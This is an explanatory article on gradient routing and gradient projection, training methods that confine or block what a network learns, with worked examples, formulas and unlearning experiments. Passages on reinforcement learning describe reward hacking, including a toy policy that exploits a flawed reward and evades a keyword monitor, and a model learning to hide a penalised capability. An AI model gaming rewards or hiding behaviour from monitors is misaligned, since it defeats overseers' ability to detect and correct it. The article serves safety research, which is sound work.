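# Gradient routing and gradient projection: steering what a neural network learns by changing its parameter updates

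## How training updates a model and where one can step in

Gradient routing and gradient projection change how training updates a neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in order to control what the network learns. Gradient routing confines the effect of chosen examples to chosen parameters, so that a developer can later delete those parameters along with whatever they encode. Gradient projection removes one direction of change from an update, such as one that would weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

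Developers usually shape a model by choosing its training examples or changing how they score its answers. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposed changing the parameter updates instead, and researchers have since tried this to remove hazardous knowledge and to suppress reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the developer did not intend. Gradient projection is mainly used in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, which can weaken existing safeguards.

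### Loss, gradient and backpropagation

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training it requires a single number, called the loss, that measures how badly it did on an example. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. A positive entry means that raising the parameter slightly would increase the loss, so training should lower the parameter.

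Backpropagation computes this list. The network first runs forward, from input to loss. The computation then moves back one layer at a time, using the chain rule to get each layer's derivatives from those of the layer after it. One backward sweep yields every entry, and Kingma and Ba (2014) state in *Adam* that this takes the same order of computation as evaluating the function once. The signal for an early layer passes through the later ones, so a developer can also block it along the way.

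Training usually averages the gradients from a batch of examples. A developer can treat each example's gradient differently before this step but not after it, because the average can't be separated back into the individual gradients.

### One optimizer step

The optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into an update. Plain gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its gradient entry:

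$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, g$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $g$ for the gradient and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, a small positive number. If a network has only two parameters, the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the learning rate is 0.1, the step lowers the first parameter by 0.3 and the second by 0.4. Training then repeats this process with the next batch, often hundreds of thousands of times.

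Most of the experiments in this field use Adam, the optimizer of Kingma and Ba, or its close variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

The average $m$ supplies momentum, so the parameter moves according to the recent trend of its gradients and not just the latest one. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, the recent typical size of the gradient, evens out the scale, so a parameter whose gradient is always near 0.001 moves about as far per step as one whose gradient is always near 10. The hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggest $\beta_1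 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so the size estimate averages over many more steps than the momentum does. They also note that multiplying all gradients by a constant leaves the step unchanged, because the constant cancels between the numerator and the denominator. This is usually convenient, but it can also cancel the effect of rescaling gradients on purpose.

### Where the loss comes from

In supervised training, the examples contain the right answers. For a language model, the right answer is the token that came next in the text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Pretraining on web text works this way, and so does much fine-tuning.

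In reinforcement learning there is no given answer to copy. The model, which the literature then calls the policy, writes its own responses, and a reward function gives each a number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces policy-gradient methods to one product: the direction in parameter space that makes a response more likely, times a number for how good the response was. That number is usually the advantage, the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward for the same prompt. A response with positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with negative advantage less so. Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient as it was but makes it far less noisy. GRPO, a method that DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model, samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes, in the formula given by *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of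 Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026),

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If one of four responses receives a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, that response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58.

### Data, score and update

A developer can intervene in a training step at three points, by choosing which examples enter the batch, how to score them, or what to do with the resulting gradients. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy environment small enough to show all three on one step. A model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and earns 1.0 for a correct answer. The reward function has a deliberate flaw, which adds 0.1 for an intensifier such as "actually" or "indeed". A monitor, a classifier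 that flags unwanted behaviour, catches "actually" but misses "indeed".

Suppose the model samples the four replies below. The rewards come from the environment, and the advantages are calculated using the GRPO formula, with an illustrative penalty of 1 point.

| Reply | Reward | Flagged? | Advantage, no intervention | Advantage, flagged replies penalised | Advantage, flagged replies dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
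| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | no | 0.42 | 0.84 | −1.00 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | yes | 0.65 | −0.28 | – |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | no | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | yes | −1.72 | −1.52 | – |

The penalty works on "actually" and makes "indeed" the best reply in the group. Data filtering, which drops the flagged replies, does worse on this step. Because only two replies remain, the formula stretches the 0.1 gap between them to the full range, which makes the honest answer less likely.

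Gradient routing would leave all four rewards unchanged. The flagged replies would update only a part of the network set aside for unwanted behaviour, while the unflagged ones would update the whole network. The monitor misses the "indeed" reply, so in a single step routing does nothing to limit what that reply changes. Over many steps it may help. If the set-aside part has already learned from "actually" that intensifiers earn more reward, it may take up most of what "indeed" would have taught the rest of the network. Cloud and colleagues call this hypothesis absorption, and the case for routing depends largely on whether it holds.

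### Why researchers looked past data and reward

The banana example illustrates, on a small scale, one motive for these methods. Ward and colleagues observe that monitors make systematic errors, whether they are keyword detectors or language models acting as judges. If the monitor's output is part of the reward, a policy that misbehaves in ways the monitor misses gets more reward than one that misbehaves openly, so training favours it. Their method uses the monitor's output only to choose which parameters to update, so evading the monitor brings no extra reward. In *Gradient Routing*, a talk on work he had supervised, Turner (2024) warned more generally that penalising a model for a capability on certain data can create an incentive to keep the capability and just not show it there. He proposed instead to let the learning happen and control where in the network it happens.

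The other motive is the difficulty of labeling data. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) explain why it is hard to filter hazardous biology out of a pretraining corpus. Good labels are expensive at that scale, unwanted passages sit inside harmless documents, and much of the knowledge has both good and bad uses. They cite a classifier that finds 98% of the hazardous biology, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous biology, and using it means discarding more than 8% of the training data. A stricter threshold would keep more harmless text but also miss more hazardous text. They worry more about the missed text in larger models, which learn more from fewer examples.

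Neither motive is evidence that changing the update works better. Errors in the labels remain when the labels are used to select a mask, and experiments are needed to test whether routing is less affected by those errors.

### Masking, routing and projection in formulas

A gradient mask $M$ is a list of multipliers, one per parameter and usually 0 or 1. Masking multiplies the gradient by it entry by entry:

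$$\tilde g = M \odot g$$

With the gradient $(3, 4)$ from before and the mask $(0, 1)$, only the second parameter learns. Fixed masks are nothing unusual, since freezing part of a network during fine-tuning amounts to one. Routing makes the mask depend on the example. For a batch of $N$ examples with individual gradients $g_i$,

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(x_i)\odot g_i$$

This formula also shows how routing differs from the data and reward levers. Dropping example $i$ multiplies the whole of $g_i$ by zero. Changing its advantage multiplies the whole of $g_i$ by some other number. In both cases one number applies to every parameter, whereas $M(x_i)$ can let an example change one parameter and not its neighbour. The predictions of the network on that example stay as they were, because masking affects only the backward computation. (Cloud and colleagues define routing more generally,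 with weights on the connections through which the gradient flows.)

Projection removes the part of an update that points along a chosen direction. If $u$ is a direction of length 1, then

$$\tilde g = g - (g\cdot u)\,u$$

Let $u$ be the direction in which both parameters rise equally. The gradient $(3, 4)$ has a component of $(3.5, 3.5)$ along $u$, and subtracting it leaves $(-0.5, 0.5)$. Both parameters still move, but their sum stays fixed, and the first now moves up instead of down. A 0/1 mask is the special case in which each forbidden direction changes only one parameter.

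With Adam, a parameter keeps moving even if a mask zeroes its gradient on one step, because 90% of the momentum from earlier steps remains. This is mostly harmless for routing, since the leftover motion comes from examples that were allowed to change the parameter. Rescaling causes more trouble, because Adam divides by the typical gradient size. Ward and colleagues double the gradient of flagged samples in the set-aside parameters and zero it elsewhere, and this division would cancel the resulting change in each part's overall gradient scale. They therefore estimate the typical size from the gradient before routing.

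Adam's division can move the parameters in the direction that projection was meant to block. If Adam divides the two entries of $(-0.5, 0.5)$ by 1 and 2, the result is $(-0.5, 0.25)$, and the sum of the parameters changes again. Preventing this requires projecting the final update, after Adam has scaled it.

### Forget data, ablation and the relearning test

Research on removing knowledge uses terms from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose something specific. Forget data are examples of what the model should end up without, and retain data are examples of what it should keep. Cloud and colleagues used a collection of children's stories and labelled every story that mentions a forest, a tree or woodland as forget data. In practice labels rarely cover everything, so Shilov and colleagues add a third set of unlabelled examples that may belong to either group.

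The network's parameters are divided to match. The forget parameters are set aside for the unwanted material, and the retain parameters are the rest. After training, the developer ablates the forget parameters by setting them to zero or deleting them. If routing worked, this removes the unwanted knowledge, and the remaining network does about as well as before on retain data.

A high loss on forget data after ablation is weak evidence that removal succeeded, because a model can perform badly on a subject and still contain most of what it needs to perform well. The relearning test therefore fine-tunes the model on some of the forget data and measures how quickly its performance recovers. Cloud and colleagues retrain on 64 forget stories and record the lowest loss the model reaches on other stories of that type. Shilov and colleagues count how many tokens of forget data it takes for the model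 to match one from which nothing was removed. The treated model should be compared with a model that never saw the forget data, since even that model would learn the subject from fine-tuning. Removal has succeeded if the treated model relearns the subject no faster than the other model learns it.

The method that most often serves as a comparison in these tests is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. According to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), it remains one of the most widely used unlearning methods. Researchers credit it to Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, though one version of that paper describes a close relative called CUT, which pushes the model toward the internal state of a novice in the subject. RMU starts from a finished model and works on its representations, the lists of numbers that a layer passes on to the next. In the notation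 of *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, its loss is

$$\left\|h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \beta\left\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\theta_0}(x_r)\right\|^2$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the representation of a text $x$ at a chosen layer. The left term drives the representation of forget text $x_f$ toward a random direction $u$ with a set length $c$, so that later layers receive noise where they used to receive content. The right term holds the representation of retain text $x_r$ close to what the original model $\theta_0$ produced, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. RMU thus changes the loss and leaves the optimizer step alone. It sets no parameters aside in advance, so there is no separate part of the network to delete when it finishes.

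## How gradient routing decides which parameters an example changes

Gradient routing, unlike RMU, sets aside forget parameters before training begins. Flagged examples should change those parameters and ideally no others. But an example can influence a parameter through several paths, and versions of the method differ in which ones they block.

### A multiplier on every edge

A network and its loss together form a computational graph. The nodes are the quantities that the network computes on the way from input to loss, such as a neuron's activation, which is its output for the current input. An edge links each quantity to whatever the network computes directly from it. To find how the loss depends on a node $v$, backpropagation takes every node $u$ that uses $v$ directly, multiplies the derivative of the loss at $u$ by the derivative of $u$ with respect to $v$, and adds up the products.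 Cloud and colleagues put an extra multiplier $\alpha$ on each edge:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{child}(v)}\alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\;\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\;\frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

Here $z_i$ is one example, $L$ is the loss, the children of $v$ are the nodes that take $v$ as input, and the tilde marks a derivative that includes the multipliers. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the gradient at that edge, so parameters reachable only through that edge get no gradient from this example. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the gradient, and negative values reverse it.

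Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged, so every region of the network still contributes to every prediction. Mixture-of-experts models instead send each input through only some of their modules, which separates the computation as well as the learning.

Storing a multiplier for every edge and every example would take a great deal of memory. In practice Cloud and colleagues mask only the outputs of a few layers, and they assign masks by group, for instance one mask for all forget data. The extra work is then one multiplication per masked activation, which is negligible next to the matrix multiplications a network performs anyway. Their sample code, written for the PyTorch programming library, needs two lines per layer:

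```
act = layer(x)
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

The function `detach()` returns the same numbers but makes PyTorch treat them as constants when it computes gradients. Suppose `act` is 5 and `mask` is 0.25. The term `mask * act` contributes 1.25 and the term with `detach()` contributes 3.75, so the layer still outputs 5. In the backward pass, `mask * act` has a derivative of 0.25 with respect to `act` and the detached term has a derivative of 0, so the gradient that reaches `act` is multiplied by 0.25. A mask of 1 lets the full gradient through, and a mask of 0 blocks it.

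The same line works for negative masks. With a mask of −0.75, the two terms are −3.75 and 8.75, which still add up to 5, but the gradient's sign is reversed. Cloud and colleagues used this value in their experiment on children's stories. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers of a 28-million-parameter model, let forget stories fully update the new neurons, and set the multiplier for the original neurons token by token. The token "tree", which occurs only in forget stories, had a multiplier of −0.75. The token "bird" occurs in both kinds of story but about four times as often in forget stories, and its multiplier works out to about 0.27. The token "the" had a multiplier of 1.

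A negative multiplier trains the original neurons to predict "tree" badly, which goes further than keeping them from learning it. A high forget loss after ablation in that experiment may therefore partly reflect active suppression. A later run on a 0.7-billion-parameter model used a multiplier of −0.00000005, which is effectively zero.

There is no theory for choosing where to put the masks. Cloud and colleagues compare the choice to designing a network's architecture, which people do by intuition and small trials, and they report that results are sensitive to where the masks go. Their language models are Transformers, in which attention layers (which move information between positions in the text) alternate with layers of neurons called MLPs. They routed forget data to MLP neurons, partly because earlier research had located factual knowledge there. When they tried routing it to attention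 heads, the units of an attention layer, ablation badly damaged performance on retain data.

### The first demonstrations

The simplest early test used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input to a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. Cloud and colleagues trained one with a code of 32 numbers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Gradients from the digits 0 to 4 could enter the encoder only through the top 16 numbers, and gradients from 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16. To check what each half contained, they trained a separate decoder on it without letting this training alter the code. The decoder for the bottom half reconstructed the digits 5 to 9 with an average pixel error of 0.08. Its error on 0 to 4 was 0.32, and its output for those digits hardly varied from one image to the next.

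The split depended on both routing and a regularisation penalty in the loss, which pushes the numbers in the code towards zero unless they are needed by penalising their absolute size. When Cloud and colleagues removed the penalty, the split disappeared, and the bottom half could be used to reconstruct either all ten digits or none, depending on how they arranged the main decoder. When they kept the penalty and removed the routing, both groups of digits had an error of 0.13. Handwritten digits share strokes and curves, so a code learned for some of them suits the others. An autoencoder trained without the penalty on only 5 to 9 produced a code from which a decoder could reconstruct 0 to 4 just as well. Cloud and colleagues therefore call the separation of digits "unnatural" and say that it takes heavy regularisation. Because the mask was applied at the encoder's output, all ten digits still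 trained the encoder's earlier layers.

Their other early demonstration used the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer of a Transformer reads from and adds to. While training a 303-million-parameter model on educational web text, they routed a single token, `_California` (the underscore stands for the space before the word). Wherever this was the next token, they zeroed the gradient at every entry of the residual stream except entry 0, in layers 6 to 18 of 20. After training, they ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's output weights lined up with entry 0. California came first, followed closely by Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed.

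This suggested that a narrow label can localise a broader concept, although the 300 closest tokens also include "timeout" and "villain". Adding −30 to that one entry while the model wrote text was enough to change the text's subject. Four of the five steered samples that Cloud and colleagues print mention California, compared with none of the five unsteered ones. The samples show that the entry has an effect, but there are too few to give more than a little idea of how reliable that effect is.

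### Activation masks and parameter masks

All of these experiments apply the mask to activations. Shilov and colleagues argue that this still lets forget data change some weights and distorts the learning of other weights. Their alternative, selective gradient masking (SGTM), computes the gradients of all parameters normally, then sets those of the retain parameters to zero before the optimizer uses them.

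An invented network with five weights shows the difference. The weight $c$, in the forget part of an earlier layer, turns an input of 1 into $x = c$. Two hidden units follow, a retain unit that computes $h_r = w_r x$ and a forget unit that computes $h_f = w_f x$. The prediction is $y = v_r h_r + v_f h_f$. Let $c = 1$, $w_r = 2$, $v_r = -1$, $w_f = 1$ and $v_f = 1$, so the prediction is −1. A flagged example has the target −2, and the loss is half the squared error.

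| Weight | Ordinary gradient | With an activation mask on $h_r$ | With a mask on the retain parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_r$, into the retain unit | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $v_r$, out of the retain unit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $w_f$, into the forget unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $v_f$, out of the forget unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $c$, earlier in the network | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The activation mask stops the flagged example from changing $w_r$, but not $v_r$. The gradient of $v_r$ is the output error times the activation $h_r$, so computing it doesn't require passing any signal back through $h_r$. The flagged example therefore changes $v_r$, which remains after ablation.

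The activation mask distorts the update to the early weight $c$. The prediction equals $-c$, so $c$ should rise to bring the prediction closer to −2, and its ordinary gradient of −1 would raise it. The activation mask removes the part of the signal that came back through the retain unit, leaving only the forget unit's part, which has the opposite sign, so the update lowers $c$. A parameter mask leaves the backward signal intact and discards only the gradients for $w_r$ and $v_r$. In a real Transformer, the residual stream lets the signal bypass the masked neurons, so the distortion will usually be less drastic than in this example.

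In a Transformer, the weights that correspond to $v_r$ are the MLP's second weight matrix, which writes the hidden units' output back to the residual stream, and the attention layer's output matrix. Forget data can still change both matrices and their bias terms (constants added to the output) under activation masks. It can also change every layer that has no mask, and the story experiment masked only five of the model's eight layers.

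SGTM instead divides the parameters in every block. In the 254-million-parameter model that Shilov and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, the forget part of each block is one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, along with the weights into and out of them. Almost everything else counts as retain parameters, including the bias terms after the second MLP matrix and the attention output matrix. Forget and retain data both update the small normalisation layers, and in an experiment with English and Spanish stories, both also updated the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers.

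In comparisons by Shilov and colleagues, SGTM, which closes these paths, removed more of the target knowledge than activation masks did and kept more general ability. When they let both kinds of data update the output matrices, the loss on general text improved, but the trade-off between keeping general ability and forgetting the target knowledge became worse than with data filtering.

Parameter masks are less convenient than activation masks when a batch mixes flagged and unflagged examples. Activations have a separate row for each example, so a single backward pass can apply a different mask to each. Parameter gradients are normally combined across the batch, so a developer has to compute them separately for flagged and unflagged examples, for instance in two backward passes.

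### How SGTM treats each kind of data

SGTM masks the gradients of forget data and also changes the forward pass for retain data. This second change means that SGTM, unlike the original method, alters some predictions during training.

| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Forget parameters | Retain parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | normal | retain gradients set to 0 | change | stay |
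| Unlabelled | normal | normal | change | change |
| Retain | forget parameters set to 0 | normal | stay | change |

A forget example runs through the whole network, and the retain and forget parameters both contribute to the prediction. The forget parameters learn whatever the retain parameters don't already predict, so they would make little sense as a separate model.

For a retain example, the forget parameters are temporarily set to zero, so the network makes its prediction without them, as it will after ablation. No gradient mask is needed, because the gradients of the forget parameters are also zero. The gradient of a weight leading out of a forget unit is proportional to the unit's activation, which is zero, and the gradient of a weight leading into the unit is proportional to its outgoing weights, which are zero too. The forget parameters are then restored unchanged for the next forget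 or unlabelled example.

Unlabelled examples train the whole network in the usual way. Labelling mistakes can do harm among these examples, which also make up most of the data. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues put only a random 10% of the non-biology text in the retain group and left the other 90% unlabelled. They intend the forget and retain labels for examples that a classifier classifies with high confidence. This matters most for the retain label, because a hazardous text wrongly labelled as retain data can change only the retain parameters, whereas without a label it might also change the forget parameters.

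### Why switching off the forget parameters matters

Another invented example shows the effect of the retain row. A model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and always predicts $a+b$. Half the data are ordinary, with target 1, and half are flagged, with target 3. The loss is half the squared error. The parameter $b$ is the forget part, so the aim is for the model to predict 1 after $b$ is deleted.

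Suppose first that ordinary data update both parameters while flagged data update only $b$. This is what happens with a gradient mask alone. Writing $s$ for the sum $a+b$, one step on an ordinary and a flagged example changes the parameters by

$$\Delta a = -\alpha\,(s-1), \qquad \Delta b = -\alpha\,\big[(s-1)+(s-3)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is now the learning rate. The sum therefore changes by $-\alpha(3s-5)$ and settles at 5/3. The parameters themselves never settle. At a sum of 5/3, ordinary data find the prediction too high and lower both parameters, while flagged data find it too low and can raise only $b$. At every step $a$ falls by $\tfrac{2}{3}\alpha$ and $b$ rises by the same amount. No stopping point exists, because $a$ comes to rest only at a sum of 1 and $b$ only at a sum of 2. If both start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, then after 100 steps $a$ is about −6.1 and $b$ about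 7.8. The loss looks stable throughout, but deleting $b$ leaves a model that predicts −6.1.

Now run ordinary data with $b$ set to zero and let them update only $a$, as in SGTM's treatment of retain data:

$$\Delta a = -\alpha\,(a-1), \qquad \Delta b = -\alpha\,(a+b-3)$$

Training settles at $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. The full model predicts 3, and deleting $b$ changes the prediction to 1, as intended. The full model is wrong on ordinary data, but this doesn't matter if the developer only uses the model without $b$.

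If only a quarter of the ordinary examples run with $b$ switched off and the others update both parameters, the result is intermediate. The parameters stop drifting, but they settle at $a \approx -2.4$ and $b \approx 4.6$. Weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each step, also stops the drift but doesn't correct the values. When it adds a tenth of each parameter's value to its gradient, $a$ settles at about −6.1.

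The most important simplification is that this model has no input, so it has to give the same prediction for ordinary and flagged data, and $b$ always interferes with the prediction for ordinary data. In a language model, the forget neurons can respond to a text about forests and stay nearly inactive on a text about football, so the two kinds of data hardly conflict. The toy model also has no unlabelled forget data and no features that both kinds of data need. It shows that a gradient mask alone doesn't guarantee a usable model after ablation, but it can't show how large the problem is in a real network.

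Cloud and colleagues suspected something similar in their language models. They describe an "internal tug of war" in which updates to the original neurons keep making the routed tokens less likely, while updates to the added neurons make them more likely. This could raise the forget loss after ablation even if no knowledge had moved to the added neurons. Their preliminary measurements suggest that a simple tug of war doesn't explain the results, since it should have raised the loss most on the routed tokens. Compared with a model trained only on retain stories, the ablated model had a higher loss on the forget tokens that had not been routed and a lower loss on those that had. They still regard the learning dynamics of gradient routing as an open question.

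### What Adam does to a mask

The toy example used plain gradient descent. Under Adam, leftover momentum keeps moving a parameter after its gradient is masked. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, this adds up to nine full steps if the gradient was steady before the mask set it to zero and Adam's estimate of the gradient's size barely changes afterwards. AdamW also applies weight decay whether or not there is a gradient, which shrinks a parameter by 0.06% per step at the peak learning rate in the Wikipedia settings of Shilov and colleagues. Neither effect uses information from the masked example, but a developer who needs certain parameters to stay exactly fixed has to block the final update, not just the gradient.

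Adam's division by the typical gradient size matters more for GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), which Ward and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning. GRAFT adds two adapters (small sets of new parameters) of equal size to a frozen model, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. It multiplies the gradients of flagged responses by 0 in the retain adapter and by 2 in the forget adapter.

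The doubling keeps the total update toward the flagged behaviour about as large as it would be without routing. If flagged responses changed the forget adapter only at the normal rate, the model as a whole would learn flagged behaviour more slowly than unflagged behaviour. The monitor would then act as a hidden penalty on flagged behaviour, which GRAFT is supposed to avoid.

Suppose the monitor flags half of the responses in every batch, and each response has a gradient of 1 for one parameter in each adapter. Leaving aside the anchor updates, the average gradient is 0.5 for the retain parameter and 1.5 for the forget parameter. Ordinary Adam divides each average by its typical size, so both parameters take a step of relative size 1, as they would without routing. Flagged responses still do not affect the direction of the retain parameter's step, but the factors 0 and 2 no longer affect how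 far each parameter moves.

Ward and colleagues repair this by feeding Adam's two averages with different gradients:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,\bar g^{\,2}$$

The momentum $m$ uses the routed gradient $g$, with its factors of 0 and 2, while the size estimate $v$ uses the unrouted gradient $\bar g$, in which both factors are 1. In the example, $\bar g$ is 1 for both parameters, so the retain parameter takes a step of 0.5 and the forget parameter takes a step of 1.5, the same total as for two unrouted parameters.

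The repair also helps when a mask lets gradients through only rarely. If a parameter receives a gradient of 1 on one step in a hundred and zero otherwise, its root-mean-square gradient is 0.1. Ordinary Adam then moves it about ten times as far for each nonzero gradient as it would move a parameter whose gradient is 1 on every step. If the size estimate comes from unrouted gradients that stay near 1, this magnification disappears. However, flagged responses regain a small influence on the retain adapter. They can't change the direction of its steps, but one with a large gradient raises the size estimate and shortens the next steps.

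## Removing a field of knowledge learned in pretraining

Data filtering is the main alternative to gradient routing in pretraining. With perfect labels, filtering keeps all forget data out of training, so the model can't learn from it, and Shilov and colleagues don't expect routing to do better. The case for routing therefore depends on how the two methods compare when labels are incomplete, and on how much routing reduces the model's general ability.

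### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues made the first comparison with their 28-million-parameter story model, trained on 400,000 stories, a fifth of them forget stories about trees or woods. Their procedure, Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA), adds neurons, routes forget tokens to them and then deletes those neurons. Deletion also damages other abilities, so they briefly train the model on 64 retain stories and keep the version with the lowest loss on those stories, which usually appears within two training steps.

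To imitate incomplete labelling, they removed the labels from a varying share of the forget stories and treated those stories as retain stories. They compared ERA with data filtering, RMU and DEMix, an architecture that sends forget and retain text through separate expert modules. After training the DEMix model, they deleted its forget expert.

With complete labels, routing had no advantage over filtering. RMU produced the highest forget loss at first, but retraining on 64 forget stories reversed most of the increase. The filtered model was the most resistant to retraining. ERA had a higher forget loss than RMU after retraining, partly because of general damage to the model. When Cloud and colleagues corrected for that damage, the two methods performed equally.

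When some labels were missing, ERA raised the forget loss more than filtering did, both before and after retraining. It also raised the loss on ordinary stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed. This increase was therefore largest when labels were complete, which is also when filtering worked best.

DEMix worked only when the labels were complete. When any labels were missing, its retain expert predicted forget stories better than its forget expert did, because the retain expert had trained on the unlabelled forget stories as well as the much larger retain set. Reserving parameters for labelled data is therefore not enough to make the model use those parameters to learn from unlabelled data too.

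Cloud and colleagues also ran a control that added, deleted and repaired neurons without any routing. Deleting the neurons barely changed the control model's losses, so routing caused the effect in ERA. However, the negative multipliers in this experiment could have trained the remaining neurons to suppress certain words without removing the knowledge, and the control doesn't rule this out.

Some printed samples from models trained on 1.6 million stories suggest suppression. Given an opening about a big oak tree, a model trained without any forget stories wrote fluently about an oak named Bob who goes to a store for thread. It seems not to have learned what an oak is. The ERA model wrote broken sentences. In a story about a girl called Lily, it placed a lost toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy", where it seems unable to produce the missing word "tree". Cloud and colleagues print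 only two samples per model and prompt, so this is weak evidence at most.

### Twenty virology tokens in a larger model

Cloud and colleagues then tried the method on a 0.7-billion-parameter model with a more realistic target. They trained it on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus roughly half of the biology texts in the forget data of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

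After deleting those neurons, the researchers trained the model on about 4 million tokens of web text to repair it. They then retrained it for 20 steps on two of the biology texts and recorded its lowest loss on other biology texts.

| Test text | Loss before ablation | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology forget text | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Biology forget text, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
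| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deletion alone was not selective, raising the loss by 1.939 on general text and by 1.687 on biology. After the repair and retraining, the loss remained 0.182 above its starting point on biology but only 0.032 above it on general text. The model therefore assigned the correct next token about 17% less probability on biology and 3% less on general text, as a geometric average. Excluding the routed tokens, the loss on biology was still 0.171 higher, so the increase was not limited to those 20 words.

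Cloud and colleagues take this as evidence of robust removal. But they compared the model only with itself before ablation, so the result can't show how routing compares with filtering at this size. The repair may also have contributed to the gap, since general web text contains little virology and training on it would restore general ability first. Removing 80 neurons per layer from an unrouted model and repairing it the same way would show how much the repair contributed. Retraining on two texts is also a mild test compared with what a determined attacker could do.

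### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM, the variant that masks parameter gradients, in a more thorough comparison. They used Claude 3 Haiku to translate a collection of English children's stories into Spanish, then trained 64-million-parameter models on both versions, 1.2 billion tokens in all. The Spanish stories were the forget data. In each block, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units formed the forget part. The researchers labeled a quarter of the English stories as retain data and left the rest unlabeled.

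They then moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group, as if a classifier had missed them. The SGTM models and the filtered models both trained on these stories as usual.

The suppression visible in the oak stories would inflate a forget loss. To guard against this, Shilov and colleagues fitted one adjustable correction for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary after training each model, using both English and Spanish text. If ablation has made a Spanish word nearly impossible, the correction can make it possible again. It can't teach the model where in a sentence the word belongs, so a loss that remains high is better evidence of missing knowledge. They applied the same correction to the filtered models.

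The forget loss of the filtered models dropped quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through the filter. The forget loss of the SGTM models declined more slowly and was higher than that of the filtered models at every nonzero error rate tested. However, the SGTM models were worse at English than the filtered models.

When 1% of the Spanish (about 7 million tokens) was unlabelled, SGTM's final loss on English was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training. Its loss on Spanish was almost the same as that of a model trained with a perfect filter. At any given English loss, SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than the filtered model, so the difference isn't explained by SGTM being a weaker model overall.

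Shilov and colleagues also varied both kinds of labelling error together. SGTM's advantage in forgetting was largest when the classifier found between 40% and 80% of the Spanish, and it disappeared when the classifier found all of it. Its disadvantage in English was largest with accurate classifiers, which found most of the Spanish and raised few false alarms, so a developer with a very good classifier would have the least reason to use routing.

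Three features of the experiment probably favour SGTM. English and Spanish share few words, so they are much easier to tell apart than hazardous and harmless biology. Spanish makes up about 60% of the tokens, so the forget parameters get far more training data than a rare subject would provide. The missing labels were artificial, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

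The second experiment used real classification errors. Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia (3.7 billion tokens) and labeled each article only with the topic that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. An article labeled as medicine could therefore contain a good deal of biology without counting as forget data. Articles labeled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens.

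The experiment compared SGTM with two data filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All models trained for the same number of steps, so the models trained on filtered data took more steps on the remaining subjects.

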